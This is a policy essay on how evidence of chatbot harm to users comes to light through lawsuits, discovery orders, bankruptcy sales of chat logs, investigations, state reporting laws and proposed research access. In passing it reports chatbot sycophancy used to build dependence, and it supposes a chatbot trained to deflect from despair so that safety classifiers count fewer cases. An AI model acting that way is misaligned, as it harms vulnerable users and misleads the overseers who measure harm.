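A judge can order disclosure much faster when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The court gave OpenAI about a week to send copies of his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman alleges that she had reported him earlier and that OpenAI had called her report "extremely serious and troubling". Her lawyers also allege that OpenAI has an undisclosed classifier for "Mass Casualty Weapons". Outsiders can use such allegations to work out which records to ask for, even before a court has tested them.

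Discovery also burdens the families who sue. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's parents for a list of the people at his memorial, photographs and eulogies. A defendant may look for other causes of a death, but requests like this could deter other families from suing.

### The order for 20 million logs

The largest known transfer of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders comes from a copyright case. The New York Times and other newspapers want to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million anonymised logs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. She found that OpenAI had not explained how handing over the logs would put users' privacy at risk, given the protective order in the case. OpenAI asked her to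 reconsider, but the court would not suspend the order in the meantime, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or planning, and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. Every conversation has at least one message, so at those rates the sample would include at least 10,000 messages of the first kind and 2,000 of the second. The protective order allows the newspapers' lawyers to use the logs only for the case, so they could not lawfully publish a study of these messages.

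The sample would also be poorly suited to studying harm. OpenAI has described it as covering December 2022 to November 2024, before the sycophantic update of April 2025. It leaves out temporary and deleted chats, and a random sample of separate conversations rarely contains one user's full history. But the order weakens any blanket claim that privacy prevents disclosure, because a judge weighed the privacy of millions of people outside the case and decided that removing names and restricting access protected them well enough.

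Users may reasonably disagree with her. They had no say. From May to September 2025, an earlier order in the same case also made OpenAI keep, as evidence, chats that users had chosen to delete.

### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reported for CNN that the terms were not available at the time. The court gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) dates the final dismissal to October.

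A settlement usually stops discovery, and documents not yet filed in court stay private. Families have good reasons to settle. A settlement spares them a trial about their child's last months and pays them without the risk of losing, but the public loses the evidence. Jones points out that nobody outside Character.AI knows whether the company trained its models on Sewell's chats. Florida has a law against agreements that conceal a public hazard, but it does not appear to have been tested in a case about a chatbot.

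Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy automatically halts most private suits against a company, including discovery, though states can generally keep enforcing their consumer laws. It also requires the company to describe what it owns, and Character.AI's description included figures that had not become public despite years of criticism.

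Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) summarises a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, that the chat histories for sale cover more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to children. The company reported 12 million current users, who averaged 120 minutes a day. That is eight times the 15 minutes that OpenAI reports for teenagers on ChatGPT, though the company's average may cover only people who opened the app on a given day.

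Morrin and colleagues had 15 reports of harm for Character.AI. With 12 million users, that is 1.25 reports per million, about eight times ChatGPT's rate. Character.AI may have had more users when those people came to harm, which would narrow the gap. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, says the data also include internal risk scores for some accounts. It is unclear what the scores measure, but if they concern users' safety, the company had at least some of the data needed for a count it never published.

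Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected to the sale. The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how the sale would affect users. Jones identifies her as Lucy L. Thomson. Her reports are meant to reach the court before any data change hands. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Bot Mutiny reports that the firm's owners are undisclosed. The company says that adults' chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but that data from under-18 accounts will not be transferred. The court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

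Keeping children's chats from an unknown buyer protects the children, but the chats could also be evidence in later cases, and the announcement does not settle whether the company will keep or delete them. Jones also wants the court to consider destroying models built on unlawfully collected data, as the Federal Trade Commission required of the weight-loss company WW in 2022. Investigators then could not rerun a harmful conversation on the original model. A court could avoid this by having a neutral custodian hold sealed copies of the chats and the models.

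### Federal and state investigations

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of an offence.

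These questions are unusually well matched to the gaps in what companies publish. The answers go to the agency, which must protect trade secrets and does not appear to have published any findings. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). New York's subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). A subpoena is legally binding, but states normally keep what they receive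 confidential until they sue or settle.

Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that Florida sued OpenAI the same month and eight more states followed on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that a harmful product was safe. They also describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to build dependence and increase engagement. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they make essentially the same argument in eight courts. Each court will rule separately on discovery and sealing, so a document kept secret in Kansas might become public in Arizona.

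Members of Congress can also ask companies for information. Republican senators Cassidy and Hawley wrote to Anthropic to ask whether it has procedures to "identify and track adverse events" and how it uses what it learns. Such a letter does not require the company to answer, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

### What California will count

SB 243, which California's governor signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year how often they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The first reports are due on 1 July 2027 and cover 2026, so companies should already be counting referrals. The reports must not contain personal information.

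The law applies to chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some voice assistants and some video game characters. The law clearly covers Replika. It probably covers ChatGPT too, because some users have created romantic partners in it, but OpenAI could argue that a general assistant falls outside the law.

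The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. In this invented example, two companies report the same total.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of them who get a referral | 90% | 30% |
| Referrals to those users | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Referrals to people who did not need one | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total reported | 10,000 | 10,000 |

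Company B has twice as many users in distress and misses most of them. The law requires companies to report the number of referrals, so a chatbot that repeats a hotline number after every refusal, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in tests by Nepal and colleagues, could add ten or more to the total in one conversation. The count would be much more informative if companies also had to report how many people received a referral, how many users they have, and how often the chatbot should have given a referral in a sample of conversations.

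SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They could then use discovery to request the records behind the published total.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It does not require an annual count of such cases. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition covers dangers such as stolen models and loss of control. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify.

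### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving independent researchers a right to company data. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. To qualify, a service must average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. At the start of 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it, and researchers' access to non-public data depends on that decision.

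A designated company must assess each year how its service could harm people's physical and mental wellbeing, including that of minors. It must also pay for an independent audit. It later publishes reports on both, but can remove confidential passages.

Researchers can request data that are not public by applying to the regulator in the country where the company is based, which for OpenAI in Europe is Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data safe, and make their results free to read. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or believes that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

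A researcher could use this procedure to request daily counts of flagged users for each model version, which would show whether distress rose after an update. The request has to concern risks within the EU, and the company could dispute its scope. If the Commission designated only the search feature, OpenAI might say that the law doesn't cover a conversation about loneliness in which ChatGPT never searched the web. The Commission could prevent that dispute by defining the service broadly in its designation. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million users in the EU would be exempt from these duties, however long people spend on them.

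### Prospectuses and outside auditors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Buyers can sue if it is false or misleading, so its statements carry more weight than those in a blog post. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in November.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, reports that about 30% of the filing, or 69,800 words, concerns risks. He finds that the company presents harms there as possible costs to itself and does not count the harm its products could do to other people. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing. In it, Anthropic also warns investors that its own public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation", an admission that it has an incentive to say less.

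This emphasis follows from the document's purpose. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue paid $20 million for each of 33 lawsuits, the total of $660 million would be 1.3% of that revenue. An investor might regard that as a minor expense, regardless of what happened to the 33 people.

Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, have no evident connection to Anthropic, and a company can fairly decline to answer for the whole industry. But his proposal could build on existing law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, and Delaware law requires such companies to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Either company could include a count of harmed users in that report, though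 the law doesn't require the count or publication of the report.

Stan reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June, at a valuation of $852 billion. A company must make such a filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Investors in a subscription business care a lot about retention, so OpenAI's prospectus may well include more about how often people return than about how the chatbot affects them.

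Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps would put into practice a voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September. Whether the auditors will examine harm to users probably depends on minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check that a company has a procedure for distressed users without checking how many such users there are. Character.AI and Replika are not among the six companies.

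### A repository for serious harms

Several proposals would replace this patchwork with regular reporting. One is an adverse-event repository, a public database of serious harms that may involve a chatbot. It could follow the reporting rules for medical devices. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes the reports without patients' names.

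A workable reporting rule would cover outcomes such as death, hospital admission or arrest. If companies had to report every user with explicit signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI alone would file about 62 million reports a year at its 2025 rate of 1.2 million a week. Companies often don't learn of these outcomes, so families, doctors and coroners would have to be able to report them too. Each entry could give the date, model version, user's age band and kind of harm, and note whether anyone has preserved the log.

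A repository still wouldn't show how common harm is. Reports rise after publicity, as they may have done for the Human Line Project's form, and some would describe illnesses unrelated to the chatbot. The repository would work best as an alarm. If reports about one model version suddenly doubled, a regulator would have a reason to demand the company's own counts.

Companies object that a duty to report known harms punishes those that look for them. The medical device rules partly address this, because filing a report is not an admission that the product caused the injury. American hospitals have stronger protection. Under a 2005 law, the error analyses they send to approved patient safety organisations are privileged, so plaintiffs generally can't obtain them, though the patient's medical record stays available. A chatbot law could likewise protect internal studies of harm while leaving chat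 logs, A/B test results and records of release decisions open to discovery.

Such a privilege might hide documents like the internal research that leaked from Facebook. Lawmakers could limit the damage by protecting a study only if the company publishes the study's main figures within, say, six months.

### Research access and fixed measures

Under a secure access scheme, an approved researcher would submit a question and the code to answer it. The code would run on the company's records inside a clean room, and a reviewer would release only totals for large enough groups, so researchers would not take away any conversations. If a question required reading transcripts, clinicians would read them on site, with the users' consent where possible.

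The privacy objection is weaker against this design than against publication, but it still applies. Logs contain secrets about partners and children who never used the chatbot, and requiring companies to keep chats longer for research would increase the amount of private data that hackers could steal or a bankruptcy court could sell. A scheme could instead run its classifiers soon after each conversation and keep the labels, with the model version and date, while the text expires on its usual schedule. The drawback is that nobody could later apply a better classifier to the old text.

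Researchers would also need a way to check the data they receive. In 2021 Facebook apologised to academics after giving them data that left out about half of its American users. The mistake emerged because the figures did not match others that Facebook had published.

Under fixed prevalence metrics, every large company would have to publish the same figures on the same dates, using definitions written by a standards body. A minimum set might be the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or dependence; the error rates of the classifier that detects those signs; and the number of people who use the product for hours every day.

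Companies could game these figures. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania rests on about three flagged messages per person, so raising the threshold from one flagged message to two could lower the count without helping anybody. Worse, a company could train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a user mentioned despair, and the classifier would then find fewer signs. Auditors could test for the first problem by holding 200 scripted conversations through ordinary accounts. If the classifier flagged 180, it would catch about 90% of such cases, give or take 4 percentage points. For the second, they would need data from outside the logs, such as surveys of users some weeks later.

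The cost looks modest for the largest companies. Four reviewers checking flagged conversations for one week a month would work 48 weeks a year in total, roughly one full-time job. Automated labelling and secure systems would cost more, but OpenAI already labels a million messages a month for its usage statistics. A small start-up has a stronger case for an exemption. Hours of use would be a better test than revenue, which could exempt an app like Character.AI. At the average of two hours a day that the company reported, its 12 million users would spend 24 million hours a day on the app.

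A company can also close the accounts of outsiders who test its chatbot or collect donated logs, or sue them for breaking its terms. In 2021 Facebook, citing privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to share the political adverts they saw. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who use only their own accounts or willing donors' chats, store personal data securely, and warn the company about dangerous faults before publishing. Companies worry that people seeking weapons instructions would claim to be researchers, but they could still block such requests because the safe harbour would protect only people who met its conditions.

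### A duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a federal duty of care that would require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. The advocacy group considers voluntary promises too weak, and cites a finding that companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

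It also argues that a duty to assess risk would likely have led OpenAI to catch the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. That is uncertain, because OpenAI was already testing its models on conversations about suicide and reporting large improvements while outside testers saw hotline referrals fall. A duty to publish test results would reveal more if someone other than the company chose the tests.

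In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects to much of the current legislation. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. Many proposals define harm vaguely or require age checks that make companies collect more personal data. Ambrose also warns against limiting time spent with chatbots and against using sycophancy as a scapegoat.

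Vagueness is a real concern here because a company that can't tell what counts as harm may block every sad conversation, which would hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. Fixed metrics would give courts and companies a common measure of what was foreseeable. Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and more research funding, so the two sides are closer on information than on liability. A federal rule that required only standard figures would spare companies a patchwork of state laws, without Congress first having to decide whether chatbots are addictive.
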